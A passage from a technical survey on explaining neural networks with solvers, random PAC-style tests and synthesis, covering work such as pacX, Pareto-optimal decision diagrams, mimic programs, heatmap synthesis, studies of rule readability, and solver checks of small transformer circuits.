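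The averaged version suits someone who wants to know which features a network relies on overall. If the features had to settle the decision on every input, the only set with no unnecessary features would contain every feature that ever affects the decision. For the ten-input network this is {x1, x2, x3}, but for a network that processes images it may be every pixel. The averaged version doesn't help the rejected applicant, because a set that settles 95% of decisions may not settle this one.

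## Random tests in place of a solver, 2017 to 2026

The proofs in the previous section need a solver that can read the network's weights. Many companies offer a network only as an online service that takes an input and returns an output, and even when the weights are public, the network may be too large for any solver. In either case, the loop can use the substitute that Angluin suggested for equivalence questions, which is to compare the proposed explanation with the network on random inputs.

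A random test limits the probability of missing an error but doesn't prove the explanation correct. If an explanation is wrong on at least 5% of inputs, each random input has at most a 95% chance of missing the error. The chance that 59 independent inputs all miss it is less than 5%, since 0.95^59 is about 0.049. This number of inputs doesn't depend on the network's size, so it is the same for the ten-input network of the first section and a network with billions of weights.

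### Finding the few features that matter

Random inputs can help the learner too. *Explaining AI Decisions Using Efficient Methods for Learning Sparse Boolean Formulae* (Jha, Sahai and colleagues, 2018) deals with decisions that depend on only a few of hundreds of possible features. It extends their 2017 conference paper, *On learning sparse Boolean formulae for explaining AI decisions*.

The method draws random inputs until two of them get different outputs, then narrows down the difference by binary search. On the ten-input network, the first two inputs might be 1101001011, with output 1, and 0010101100, with output 0. They differ on eight features. The method builds an input halfway between them, which takes half of these features from one input and half from the other, and runs the network on it. The new input replaces whichever of the two has the same output:

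| Run | New input | Output | Features on which the pair still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1101101100 | 1 | x1, x2, x3, x4 |
| 2 | 1110101100 | 1 | x1, x2 |
| 3 | 1010101100 | 1 | x1 |

The last input and 0010101100 differ only on x1 but get different outputs, so x1 matters. With a million features, the search would take about 20 runs.

The method then repeats the search with x1 held at 1 and again with x1 held at 0. With x1 at 1, it finds x2 and x3. With x1 at 0, the output never changes, so the method needs a rule for when to stop looking. If at most k features matter, they have at most 2^k combinations of values, and each combination appears in a random input with probability at least 1/2^k. To be confident at level κ that the output is constant, the method draws 2^k · ln(1/(1 − κ)) inputs. For three features and 95% confidence, that is 24 inputs.

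Once the k relevant features are known, finding the formula takes at most 2^k more runs, or eight here. For this step, Jha and colleagues use distinguishing inputs, as in the 2010 work on program components.

In slides on the method, Jha and Lincoln, in *On Computing Relevant Parameters of Decision Functions*, give the number of runs needed to find the relevant features as

2^(2k) · ln(n / (1 − κ))

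where n is the number of features. With three relevant features and 95% confidence, this gives 339 runs for n = 10, 634 for a thousand features and 1,076 for a million. Irrelevant features therefore add very little work. But each additional relevant feature multiplies the number by four, and with ten relevant features out of a thousand it exceeds ten million.

*Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) proves that any method that only runs the network needs on the order of 2^k + log n runs, even if 80% accuracy is enough. The number of runs grows exponentially in k because each of the 2^k combinations can have its own output, and testing some of them gives no information about the rest.

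The 2018 paper adds a second algorithm, a random walk. Each step picks a feature at random, flips it with probability one half and checks whether the output changes. The paper's bound for the walk grows roughly as 2^k instead of 4^k, but it looks too optimistic because the derivation treats each step as picking from the k relevant features, when the walk picks from all n. With one relevant feature among 1,000, the formula gives about 79 runs, yet each step has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of flipping that feature.

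Jha and colleagues first tested the method on A*, a standard route-planning algorithm, using a grid of 50 by 50 cells and 177 features that describe obstacles. They asked why the route avoided a certain area. Using binary search, the method identified obstacles in two particular cells as the reason, with 90% confidence, after 48 runs that took about two minutes. The random walk needed 65 runs for the same question, but fewer runs than binary search for two others. In a simulation with four robots, the method needed seven runs to trace one robot's change of destination to a door that was closed at the third time step.

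The third test used an image classifier that mistook a 4 for a 9. The binary search took 112 seconds at 80% confidence and 510 seconds at 99%. Like the other two systems, this classifier was not a neural network (it compares an image with similar training images), but the method would apply to a neural network in the same way.

The confidence level applies to a single search for a disagreement, and the method makes many, so the chance of finding every relevant feature can be lower. The user must also assume a value for k. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when ten particular features are all 1, which happens on one random input in 1,024. A user who assumed that three features matter would draw 24 inputs and, about 98% of the time, conclude that the output never changes.

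### pacX

Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, built a full counterexample loop based on a random test. Their tool, pacX, explains one of the network's classes by looking for a formula that is true exactly when the network chooses that class, within a region of inputs they call the query. The query can be a box, a neighbourhood of one input or the whole input space.

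The user also picks two small numbers, ε and δ, and a distribution from which to draw test inputs. An input inside the region is an error if the formula and the network disagree on it. If pacX returns a formula, then with probability at least 1 − δ, an input drawn from that distribution is an error with probability below ε. Computer scientists call such a result "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

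The learner is a SyGuS solver. The checker in round i draws a fresh set of random inputs, T_i, of size

|T_i| = (1/ε) · (i · ln 2 − ln δ), rounded up.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the first round needs 74 tests, which is 20 · (0.693 + 2.996) = 73.8 rounded up. The second round needs 88, the fifth 130 and the tenth 199. pacX returns the first formula that passes every test in its round.

The tests have to grow because each round is another chance for a bad formula to get lucky. Suppose the checker used 59 inputs every time, and the learner proposed 20 formulas in a row that were each wrong on 5% of inputs. The chance that at least one of them would pass is about 63%. Neider and Ghosh prove that the growing tests keep the total below δ. Take a formula whose error probability is at least ε:

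```
one random input misses the error:     probability at most 1 − ε
all inputs in round i miss it:         at most (1 − ε)^|T_i|  ≤  e^(−ε·|T_i|)
with the size of T_i put in:           e^(−ε·|T_i|)  ≤  e^(−i·ln 2 + ln δ)  =  δ/2^i
over m rounds together:                δ/2 + δ/4 + … + δ/2^m  <  δ
```

With δ = 5%, a bad formula has at most a 2.5% chance of passing in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and so on. The proof holds for any network and any distribution, but the checker must use new inputs in each round because the learner has already fitted its formula to some of the old ones.

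The test can also reject a formula that is good enough. A formula wrong on 1% of inputs meets the 5% standard, but it fails the first test about 52% of the time, and the learner then never proposes it again. With a finite grammar, the loop always ends. But if pacX reports that no explanation exists, this rules out only a perfect one, because the loop may have discarded formulas within the allowed error.

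### A known rule and three networks

To test whether pacX finds the right answer when there is one, Neider and Ghosh ran it on a small decision tree that identifies fish in a data set of zoo animals. The tree uses two of 16 features, and its rule is "has fins and does not breathe". pacX recovered the rule in 0.42 seconds, including 0.32 seconds in the learner. The checker used about 130 random inputs on average. When Neider and Ghosh restricted the region to animals that don't breathe, pacX returned the shorter formula "has fins", because the other condition always holds there.

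They then trained neural networks on three standard data sets and asked for an explanation of the region around one input, with ε = δ = 0.05 and a limit of 300 seconds. These are averages over 300 runs:

| Data set | Conditions in the formula | Accuracy | Time (s) | Learner's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 6.2 | 0.69 | 300 | 96% |
| Iris (flowers) | 7.3 | 0.85 | 300 | 98% |
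| Zoo (animals) | 6.5 | 0.89 | 300 | 99% |

pacX ran out of time on all three, so none of these formulas comes with a guarantee. They are easy to read. One for the Zoo network is "(no feathers and gives milk) or (backbone and no fins and cat-sized)". But the formulas for Adult were wrong 31% of the time, when ε allowed 5%.

When the checker is a solver, it usually takes most of the running time. Here the checker used random tests and took at most 4%, because running a small network on about a hundred inputs is quick. The learner was slow because it had to find a formula that fit every counterexample exactly, and the formula had to consist of groups of conditions joined by "and", with "or" between the groups.

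Neider and Ghosh also tried dropping this restriction. The learner became much faster, but its formulas were far larger and, on the Adult and Iris datasets, less accurate. The formulas fitted the known counterexamples too closely and failed on new inputs, so the loop spent most of its time in the checker.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose the ten-input network is used to decide on loans, and x3 is 1 for only one applicant in 50, while x1 and x2 are each 1 for half of them, independently. The formula "x1 and x2", which was wrong on 12.5% of inputs in the first section, is then wrong for only 0.5% of applicants. It meets the 5% standard and passes a test of 74 inputs about 69% of the time. If the bank later expands to a group in which x3 is 1 for half the applicants, the error rises back to 12.5%, and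 the earlier test results would not show the increase.

pacX counts an error only if the input lies inside the region, so the probability of an error can't exceed the probability of the region. If the region is so small that its probability is below ε, every formula qualifies, including one that is wrong on every input in the region.

For example, a region that fixes seven of the ten features contains eight of the 1,024 inputs, or 0.8%. If 74 test inputs come from the whole domain, they all fall outside the region about 56% of the time. The checker then accepts the learner's first proposal without having compared it with the network on any input inside the region. Drawing the test inputs from inside the region solves this problem, and the theorem permits it because the theorem holds for any distribution. Then ε limits the share of the region on which the formula is wrong.

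### Rules that random runs rarely meet

Two studies from 2026 measure how often a random test misses a rare rule, and the effect of missing it. Both concern code world models, which are programs that a language model writes to reproduce a game or a simulated machine, and that a planner then uses to choose moves. The usual way to check such a program is to compare it with the real game or simulator on random runs and accept it if every step matches. Checking a candidate explanation of a neural network poses the same problem, with the network as the black box in place of the game or simulator.

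*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) used a chess-like game on a five-by-five board. If nobody has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. If a program lacks the rule, the probability that none of 40 random games reveals the omission is (1 − 0.0253)^40, or 36%.

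A program without the rule was correct on over 98% of the positions that its planner considered. Over 2,400 games against a planner with the true rules, the planner using this program scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for one using the true rules. When a language model wrote the programs from a description that omitted the rule, nine of 20 passed the random test. None of the samples used to test those nine programs contained a game decided by the rule.

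The second study, Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, repeats the experiment with simulated machines. One is a cart on a track, with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, behind a wall. Moving the wall changes how often random driving hits it:

| Position of the wall | Random runs that hit it | Chance that 40 runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% |
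| 6 | 4.4% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% |

The formula also matched actual tests. For the wall at position 8, a separate estimate put the hit rate at 1.03%, from which the formula predicts that 66.2% of 40-run tests will miss the wall. In 300 such tests, 66.7% missed it.

A planner that relies on a program without the wall drives the cart towards the large reward, hits the wall and keeps pushing until the run ends. At position 8, its average reward was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for a planner that accounted for the wall. The first planner hit the wall in every run, while random driving hits it in about one run in 90.

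Language models then wrote the program from a description that omitted the wall and from 40 random runs. In all 20 samples in which the cart never touched the wall, the program passed the test but lacked the wall. No learner could have inferred the wall from those samples, because they would look the same without it.

When a sample did contain a contact at position 8, the models added the correct rule every time. They did not generalise from counterexamples when the obstacle was two-dimensional, such as a disc. In 156 attempts with contacts in the sample, no program contained the right region.

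These results are consistent with the PAC guarantee. If a program passes a fresh sample of N runs, its error probability is at most ln(1/δ)/N, at confidence 1 − δ. For 40 runs and 95% confidence, the limit is 7.5%. The errors from the missing game rule (2.5%) and the wall at position 8 (1.1%) are both below that limit. The checker would need 300 runs to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

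Most of the programs in these experiments had to match only the runs that the language model had already seen, which is a weaker test than pacX's. Aguilar Martín later took 650 programs that had matched their own sample perfectly and tested each on 40 new runs. Forty of the programs failed, 39 of them only because they mishandled contacts with an obstacle.

New runs also missed some errors. Four programs for a pendulum had the correct stop on one side and an invented one on the other. Three of them passed the 40 new runs and another 100, because the pendulum never swung far enough to reach the invented stop. Comparing the programs with the simulator on a regular grid of states revealed the error in all four.

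### Choosing the tests

One remedy is to draw some of the tests from the situations in which people will use the program. Aguilar Martín shows this with Beacon, a small hidden-information game designed to defeat random tests. The program has to work out which hidden states are consistent with a player's observations. A deliberately faulty version gave no wrong answers in 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but then lost every game it played. When one of the 2,000 games came from a competent player instead, the faulty version gave four wrong answers in 8,190 checks and failed the test.

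A bank could apply the same idea to explanations by drawing half of 2,000 test inputs at random and half from recent applications. If the explanation passes every test, then at 95% confidence its error rate on similar applications is at most ln(20)/1,000, or 0.3%. The bank has to know in advance which applications matter, and the tests can still miss errors on a group that is rare among recent applicants.

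The checker can also search for errors instead of relying on random inputs. On Beacon, a search that needed no competent player refuted the faulty program after expanding 17 game states. But Beacon is tiny, and such a search can take exponentially long in larger games.

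## Solvers that search for short explanations, 2021 to 2025

pacX spent nearly all of its time in the learner, which had to find a formula that fit every counterexample exactly. Solvers can do this search too. They can also drop the requirement of an exact fit and look for the explanation that best fits a fixed sample. Several groups have used them this way since 2021. In this work no checker looks for counterexamples outside the sample.

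"Best" needs a definition, because a more accurate explanation is usually longer. For the ten-input network of the first section, these are the most accurate "and"/"or" formulas with up to three features:

| Formula | Features | Inputs on which it agrees with the network |
|---|---|---|
| false | 0 | 62.5% |
| x1 | 1 | 87.5% |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 87.5% |
| x1 and (x2 or x3) | 3 | 100% |

The formula "x1 and x2" is not worth using, since "x1" is shorter and just as accurate. The other three formulas are Pareto-optimal, which means that no candidate improves on any of them in length or accuracy without being worse in the other. The choice among them depends on how much extra length a reader will accept for more accuracy.

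### Putting the trade-off into a solver

*Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a weighted MaxSAT solver to find all the Pareto-optimal explanations of a sample. Among the solutions that satisfy every hard clause, such a solver finds one with the greatest total weight of satisfied soft clauses.

Their candidate explanations are decision diagrams, which are decision trees whose branches may rejoin. The user chooses the predicates, such as "time of day", that a node may test, and sets a maximum number of nodes. In outline, the clauses are:

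```
hard   node i tests exactly one predicate
hard   each branch of node i leads to one later node or to a label
hard   m_s is true exactly when the diagram gives sample s
       the same label as the black box
soft   m_s                          weight 1 for each sample s
soft   node i is used and tests p   weight depends on the user's preference for p
soft   node i is unused             weight rewards smaller diagrams
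```

The solver receives the samples and the labels the black box gave them, but not the black box itself. The first soft clause measures accuracy, and the other two together measure simplicity. Torfah and colleagues scale both scores to between 0 and 1. The diagram with the highest total must be Pareto-optimal, because any diagram that was better on one score and no worse on the other would have a higher total.

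Their main example is an aeroplane that taxis along a runway using a camera. A monitor decides from the time of day, the clouds and the plane's starting position whether to trust the camera-based estimate of the plane's distance from the centreline. Three of the diagrams that explain the monitor have these scores:

| Diagram | Accuracy | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.71 |
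| C | 0.90 | 0.89 |

According to diagram C, the monitor treats the camera as reliable if the plane starts within 0.5 metres of the centreline, or within 2.5 metres in the morning. Diagram C's accuracy is 0.04 lower than diagram B's, and its simplicity is 0.18 higher.

### Finding every best trade-off

If these three were the only Pareto-optimal diagrams and the two scores counted equally, the totals would be 1.56, 1.65 and 1.79, and the first call to the solver would return C, which has the highest. No diagram can match C on both scores and beat it on one, because its total would be higher still. The solver can also skip any diagram that beats C on neither score, which leaves two ranges to search: simplicity above 0.89, and simplicity below 0.89 with accuracy above 0.90.

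The search adds a hard constraint that keeps the simplicity score within one of these ranges and calls the solver again. The upper range gives A and the lower range gives B. A and B each split their own range in two, and the search continues in the smaller ranges.

Sometimes the solver returns a diagram that is the best in the range it searched but no more accurate than a simpler one already found. The search discards that diagram and continues below its simplicity score. The score can take only finitely many values, so the search must end, and by then it has found a diagram for every Pareto-optimal pair of accuracy and simplicity scores.

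Most earlier tools maximise accuracy under a limit on size, and some combine accuracy and simplicity into one number, but both kinds give the user a single explanation. With the scores above, a weighted-sum tool would return C whenever accuracy's weight was between about 17% and 82% of the total, so a user who tried a few weights in the middle would never see A or B. Some Pareto-optimal explanations would not be returned under any weights. If three diagrams scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), one of the first two would always have the highest weighted total, though the third is also Pareto-optimal. The range search finds the third because it can exclude the two extremes.

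### What the sample guarantees, and the cost

Torfah and colleagues choose the sample size so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the most accurate diagram on the sample has an error rate within ε of the best in its class. If the class contains |E| diagrams, the number of samples needed is

```
ln(|E| / δ) / ε          if some diagram matches the black box exactly
2 · ln(2·|E| / δ) / ε²   otherwise
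```

The guarantee in the second case is much weaker than pacX's. If the best diagram in the class is wrong on 30% of inputs, the method may return one that is wrong on 35%.

The experiments assume the first case. Under that assumption, the runway example needs 333 samples at ε = δ = 0.05, compared with about 14,000 without it. The guarantee from the smaller sample covers only diagrams that make no errors on that sample, which excludes A, B and C.

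The assumption is also doubtful. The runway monitor is itself a decision tree with more than 800 nodes, while the diagrams have at most seven. Another black box, a loan network, has five hidden layers of 200 units. In its training data, most people under 30 were denied loans, as were most people aged 30 to 49 with a monthly income below $6,000. But the diagrams could divide ages only at 35 and 60. A network that had learned this pattern would give different results for a 29-year-old and a 31-year-old who each earned $7,000 a month, but every diagram in the class puts them in the same age group.

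The third black box is a network that predicts whether a theorem prover will solve a problem. The times below are per solver call:

| Black box | ε | Samples | Pareto-optimal points | Points explored | Median time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 0.05 | 338 | 4 | 20 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Runway monitor | 0.05 | 333 | 7 | 25 | 5.7 | 389 |
| Runway monitor | 0.03 | 555 | 5 | 26 | 11.2 | 617 |
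| Loans | 0.05 | 365 | 7 | 27 | 9.0 | 388 |
| Loans | 0.03 | 608 | 4 | 27 | 18.0 | 1,299 |

Most calls are quick, but a few take minutes, and the longest time for the loan network more than tripled when the sample grew by two thirds. At that rate, 14,000 samples look impractical. The larger samples also produced fewer Pareto-optimal points, so some of the points found with smaller samples may have been due to chance.

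### Mimic programs

Bjørner, Judson and colleagues (2023) keep the requirement of an exact fit in *Formal XAI via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*. Their mimic programs match the network's output on every example in a list. To find these programs, they write the list and a grammar as a SyGuS problem and pass it to cvc5, an SMT solver that also does synthesis.

For images, the grammar allows only comparisons between two pixels, combined by if-then-else:

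```
B := true | false | pixel ≤ pixel | if B then B else B
```

Brightening every pixel by the same amount does not change these comparisons, so the program's answer stays the same. For tables, comparing two columns such as age and blood pressure makes little sense, so each condition compares one feature with a constant. The constants come from a short list for that feature, such as its quartiles, which keeps the search small.

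In the paper's introductory example, a network labels one small image as a 7 and another as a 1. The program "if p(4,2) > p(4,3) then 7 else 1", where p(4,2) is the darkness of one pixel, fits both images but not a third, which is labelled 1. Adding a second comparison fixes the program, but so does replacing the condition with "p(2,2) > p(2,3)", which is the same length as the original. Fitting more examples therefore doesn't always require a longer program.

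The main experiment used a network with 34,000 parameters that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s with 99% accuracy. For 100 images, synthesis took 19 seconds on average. The resulting programs compared 13 pixels, while ordinary decision trees fitted to the same images used 51. Synthesis time rose steeply with the number of images, and fitting the trees took a tiny fraction of that time.

The trees could only compare single pixels with constants, so the two methods used different candidate languages, and the gap between 13 and 51 pixels is not evidence that the solver searches better than the tree-fitting algorithm. In a second experiment, on medical records with eight features, both methods used the same kind of conditions, and the mimic programs were about as large as the trees, and deeper.

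Bjørner and colleagues compared the programs with the network on images not used to build them. Programs built from 40 images agreed with the network about 90% of the time. That figure is an average over ten runs with ten test images each, so it is based on only about 100 comparisons, and the true average could easily be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

cvc5 has an internal counterexample loop, but it checks each program only against the listed examples and never runs the network. The domain, in the first section's sense, is therefore reduced to those examples. If the list contains 100 images, the final program is proven correct on those 100, and Bjørner and colleagues state that it carries no guarantee for any other.

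An outer loop could compare each finished program with the network on new images and add any disagreements to the list. A program that disagrees with the network on 10% of images would almost certainly fail pacX's first test of 74 inputs. But each failure makes the list longer, and synthesis was already slowing sharply at 100 images.

### Short formulas with some errors

In *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2023) instead limit the formula's length and accept errors. They use answer set programming, in which the user describes valid solutions with logical rules and a solver finds the best one. Within the length limit, their solver first minimises the number of errors and then the length.

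They applied this to three data sets, after turning every feature into true/false values. The length counts each feature and each "not", "and" or "or":

| Data set | Length of formula | Error on test data | Lowest error they cite from other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 6 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Breast tumours | 8 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| Radar signals | 7 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The loan formula grants a loan unless the applicant has a negative balance and wants a loan of above-median duration, with an exception for managers. It is easy to read, but its accuracy is less impressive than it appears in the comparison, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants in this data set are good risks, so granting every loan would give an error of 0.30.

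Longer formulas kept reducing the error on the data used to find them, while the error on new data levelled off. This is a reason to prefer short formulas, apart from their being easier to read. Jaakkola and colleagues point out that this reason no longer applies when the target is a network and the sample contains every possible input, because a formula that fits the sample better then describes the network better. But with many features, the sample can't include every input, and a long formula can again fit it too closely.

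### Synthesizing the method of explanation

Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, synthesize a formula that produces explanations, instead of the explanations themselves. Class activation mapping makes heatmaps that mark the parts of an image most relevant to a network's decision. An image network's last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, small grids that show where some pattern occurs in the image. The heatmap is a weighted sum of these maps:

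heatmap = α₁·A₁ + α₂·A₂ + … 

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the maps. The known methods differ in how they compute the weights α. GradCAM, for instance, uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a map would affect the score of the predicted class. AblationCAM sets one map at a time to zero and records how far the score falls.

The tool SyCAM searches for a new weight formula. Its grammar contains the components of the known methods and lets the learner add and multiply them and remove negative values. The user chooses a measure of heatmap quality. One measure, called deletion, blurs the image step by step, starting with the regions the heatmap marks most strongly, and records how far the network's confidence falls.

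An SMT solver would have to reason about all the network's weights and every pixel, so SyCAM tests each formula on images. It tries a formula on 100 images, and goes on to 1,000 and then the full set only if the formula beats the best one so far on average and on at least half of the images. To save time, it also drops formulas that score the same as an earlier one on ten images, which may discard a formula it needed. Scoring one formula on about 4,000 images can take 18 minutes. The searches ran for 6 or 24 hours and returned the best formula found:

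| Network | Measure (higher is better) | Best of four known methods | SyCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | deletion | 0.3601 | 0.3619 |
| VGG-16 | deletion | 0.1836 | 0.1883 |
| VGG-16 | insertion (the reverse of deletion) | 0.0320 | 0.0320 |
| ResNet50, chest X-rays | overlap with infected area | 0.1876 | 0.1972 |

The gains are small, and they may be smaller on new images, because the scores appear to come from the same images that guided the search. In the third row, SyCAM rediscovered ScoreCAM, one of the four known methods. This is a reasonable check on the search, but it also suggests there was little left to find in this grammar.

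The measure in the last row has a more serious problem. It counts how many of the heatmap's N strongest pixels lie inside the infected area marked in the data, where N is the number of pixels in that area. A formula chosen by this measure makes heatmaps that look right to a doctor, whether or not the network used the infected area. On one X-ray, GradCAM highlighted a region outside the body, while SyCAM's heatmap stayed closer to the infection. If the network did rely on that outside region, GradCAM's heatmap was the more faithful one. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues acknowledge that using such measures means assuming the network relies on the right region. They plan to look for formulas that are Pareto-optimal across several measures, which would at least show any conflict between deletion and overlap.

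### Does shorter mean easier to understand?

The solver-based methods for diagrams, programs and formulas all use size as a proxy for how easy an explanation is to understand, but none of the three papers tested its explanations on readers. The choice of size measure is also unsettled. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) cites work that counts only the distinct features along one path of a tree. That measure suits someone who asks about a single decision, but an auditor of the whole network has to read every path. A deep mimic program with few nodes scores well on total size and badly on path length.

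Some evidence supports the preference for short explanations. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a quiz in which 70 students applied several rule-based models. They took less than half as long with the small models that one method produced as with models from two methods that had no preference for small ones.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied one property of the rules at a time. The rules described which food and medicine suit various invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The analysis covered the answers of 367 people. Longer rule sets added around 10 seconds per question, and newly defined concepts added around 20. Repeating the same conditions in several rules added a few seconds at most. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions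 put accuracy before speed and the analysis left out people who failed the practice questions.

People were also faster when a concept was written out inside a long line than when it had its own name and definition. A solver that shortens a formula by naming its repeated parts could therefore make it slower to read.

Shorter explanations may not help much with harder questions. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people rules about how a team of robots may move in a game of capture the flag. The participants had to judge whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, and they were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. The rules ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, and neither their length nor their nesting significantly predicted correct answers. Showing the rules as English text or as a decision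 tree made no significant difference either. Participants were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This task is much harder than applying a rule to one input, since it requires reasoning about all the plans the rule allows. But an auditor who asks whether a network could ever approve a certain kind of loan faces a similar question. With a proven explanation, a solver can answer it, so the auditor does not have to work it out by reading. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed their logical formulas were interpretable, and found that none had tested that claim on people outside the research team.

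Readers don't always prefer short rules. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people, who chose the more plausible rule from each pair they were shown. The rules in a pair covered a similar number of cases but usually differed in length. People showed no general preference for the shorter rule, and in two of the four subject areas they leaned towards the longer one.

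Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish a rule's plausibility, how readily people accept it, from its comprehensibility, how correctly they can apply it. Only comprehensibility is a safe goal when explaining a network. People readily accepted the rule that cities that have hosted the Summer Olympics have a high quality of living, but gave low ratings to rules about how many records or airlines came from a city. A network may well depend on the number of airlines, and a search that favoured plausible rules would tend to hide that dependence.

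## Programs checked against parts of a transformer, 2026

A search for a short explanation can succeed only if one exists. A whole language model almost certainly has no short explanation, so researchers try to explain it one small part at a time.

A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small ordinary neural network that processes each token separately. A circuit is a small set of these parts, and the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out one task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quote mark. One way to test a circuit is to set everything outside it to zero and see whether the circuit still does the task. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026)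 goes further by using a solver to check precise claims about circuits.

### Why attention is hard for a solver

A solver can split each ReLU unit into two linear cases, but it can't split an attention head this way. The head computes a score by taking the dot product of one token's query vector and another token's key vector. Both vectors depend on the input, so the score is a sum of products of unknowns. For example, no finite list of linear cases exactly describes x·y when x and y can each take any value between 0 and 1.

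The head then uses exponentials to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplies the weights by other vectors that also depend on the input. Layer normalization, which keeps the vectors at a similar scale, adds a square root and a division. Each vector in the smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 entries, and Somani found direct encodings of the model's circuits intractable.

Somani therefore replaced the exponentials with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear rule that often gives a weight of exactly 0, and GPT-2's curved activation with a piecewise-linear one. During 5,000 extra training steps, Somani also replaced all 25 normalizations with fixed scaling factors. The products inside attention remained. The changed model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 3.206, only slightly above the 3.134 of an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same data.

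### Four claims about a circuit

Each of Somani's claims covers a declared list of prompts and only the choice between two tokens, such as a single and a double quote mark. Whether the model would rather continue with some other word doesn't count. The claims are:

- *Equivalence*: on every prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program.
- *Invariance*: prompts that differ only in irrelevant content get the same choice.
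- *Edge necessity*: for each connection in the circuit, there is a prompt on which cutting that connection changes the choice.
- *Robustness*: the choice stays the same if every entry of the circuit's final vector changes by up to ε.

Without normalization, checking robustness takes one line of arithmetic. The model scores each token by multiplying the final vector by that token's fixed weights. Suppose the weights for the two quote marks differ by 2, −1 and 0.5, and the winning mark leads by 0.07. Changing each entry of the vector by up to ε can reduce the lead by at most (2 + 1 + 0.5)·ε, so the model chooses the same mark for any ε below 0.02.

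Somani first checked these claims directly on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, trained to close quotes and brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs. The solver proved all four claims for a quote circuit with three connections and a bracket circuit with six. Running all 128 inputs would have been enough to check equivalence, as Somani points out, but robustness covers infinitely many small changes. When Somani retrained the model with a specially designed normalization still in place, the robustness check returned "unknown" on half of the inputs. Removing the normalization fixed this.

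### A counterexample with three symbols

For circuits that are hard to encode, Somani trained a small ReLU network as a surrogate that imitates the circuit on a bounded set of simplified inputs. He then searched for a short program that fits the examples, and used the solver to look for an input on which the program and the surrogate differ.

For closing quotes, the search found a program that agreed with all the examples used to fit it. The solver then found a counterexample, [!, ", !], which is a double quote mark between two exclamation marks. The program's output was a double quote, while the surrogate and the circuit both output a single one. Most people would find the program's answer more sensible, since the only quote mark in the input is a double one, but the program fails as an explanation because its output differs from the circuit's. For brackets, the solver proved that the program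 and the surrogate agree on the whole bounded domain.

Such a proof extends to the circuit only if the surrogate matches the circuit on every input in the domain. If the domain is small enough to check this by running both on every input, the program can be compared with the circuit directly in the same way. The surrogate is more useful when the domain is too large to enumerate, but then its match with the circuit is only estimated from samples.

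The search covered only one family of programs, built from parts such as counters and switches, so a different kind of program might still fit the quote circuit. The solver can reject a candidate, but nothing passes the counterexample back to the learner. Somani suggests that the search could automatically add a new condition or variable when a program is refuted, but leaves this to future work.

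### Circuits that were almost exact

At GPT-2 scale, Somani first looked for small circuits inside the modified model. In each round, Somani chose a circuit using one set of prompts, tested it once on new prompts, and then added the new prompts to the set for the next round.

| Round | Prompts used to choose the circuits | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
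| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

This is close to a counterexample loop run by hand, with random tests as the checker. It ended much as the loop does when no short explanation in the language is correct. The bracket circuit became exact in round C only by growing to 340 connections and including all 144 of the model's attention heads. The quote circuit stayed small, at 17 connections, but made one mistake. The earlier perfect scores are also weak evidence, because a circuit that is wrong on one prompt in 512 passes a test of 256 random prompts about 61% of the time.

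Both tasks consist of finding the opening mark and copying its type, so a difference in difficulty can't explain why only one circuit is small. Somani attributes the difference in size to how this particular model spreads the two behaviours across its parts.

For image networks, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search that uses verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full network across a continuous region of inputs. The proof also covers untested inputs, but only within the chosen region.

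### Building a circuit that can be proved

Somani then treated the 1,280 prompts from round C as the whole domain, with no fresh prompts held back, and built a quote circuit to fit it. Small programs replaced the query and key calculations in two attention heads. Each program selects which earlier token to copy from using only which tokens appear and where. This removes the products of unknowns, because the program's selection is fixed for any given prompt.

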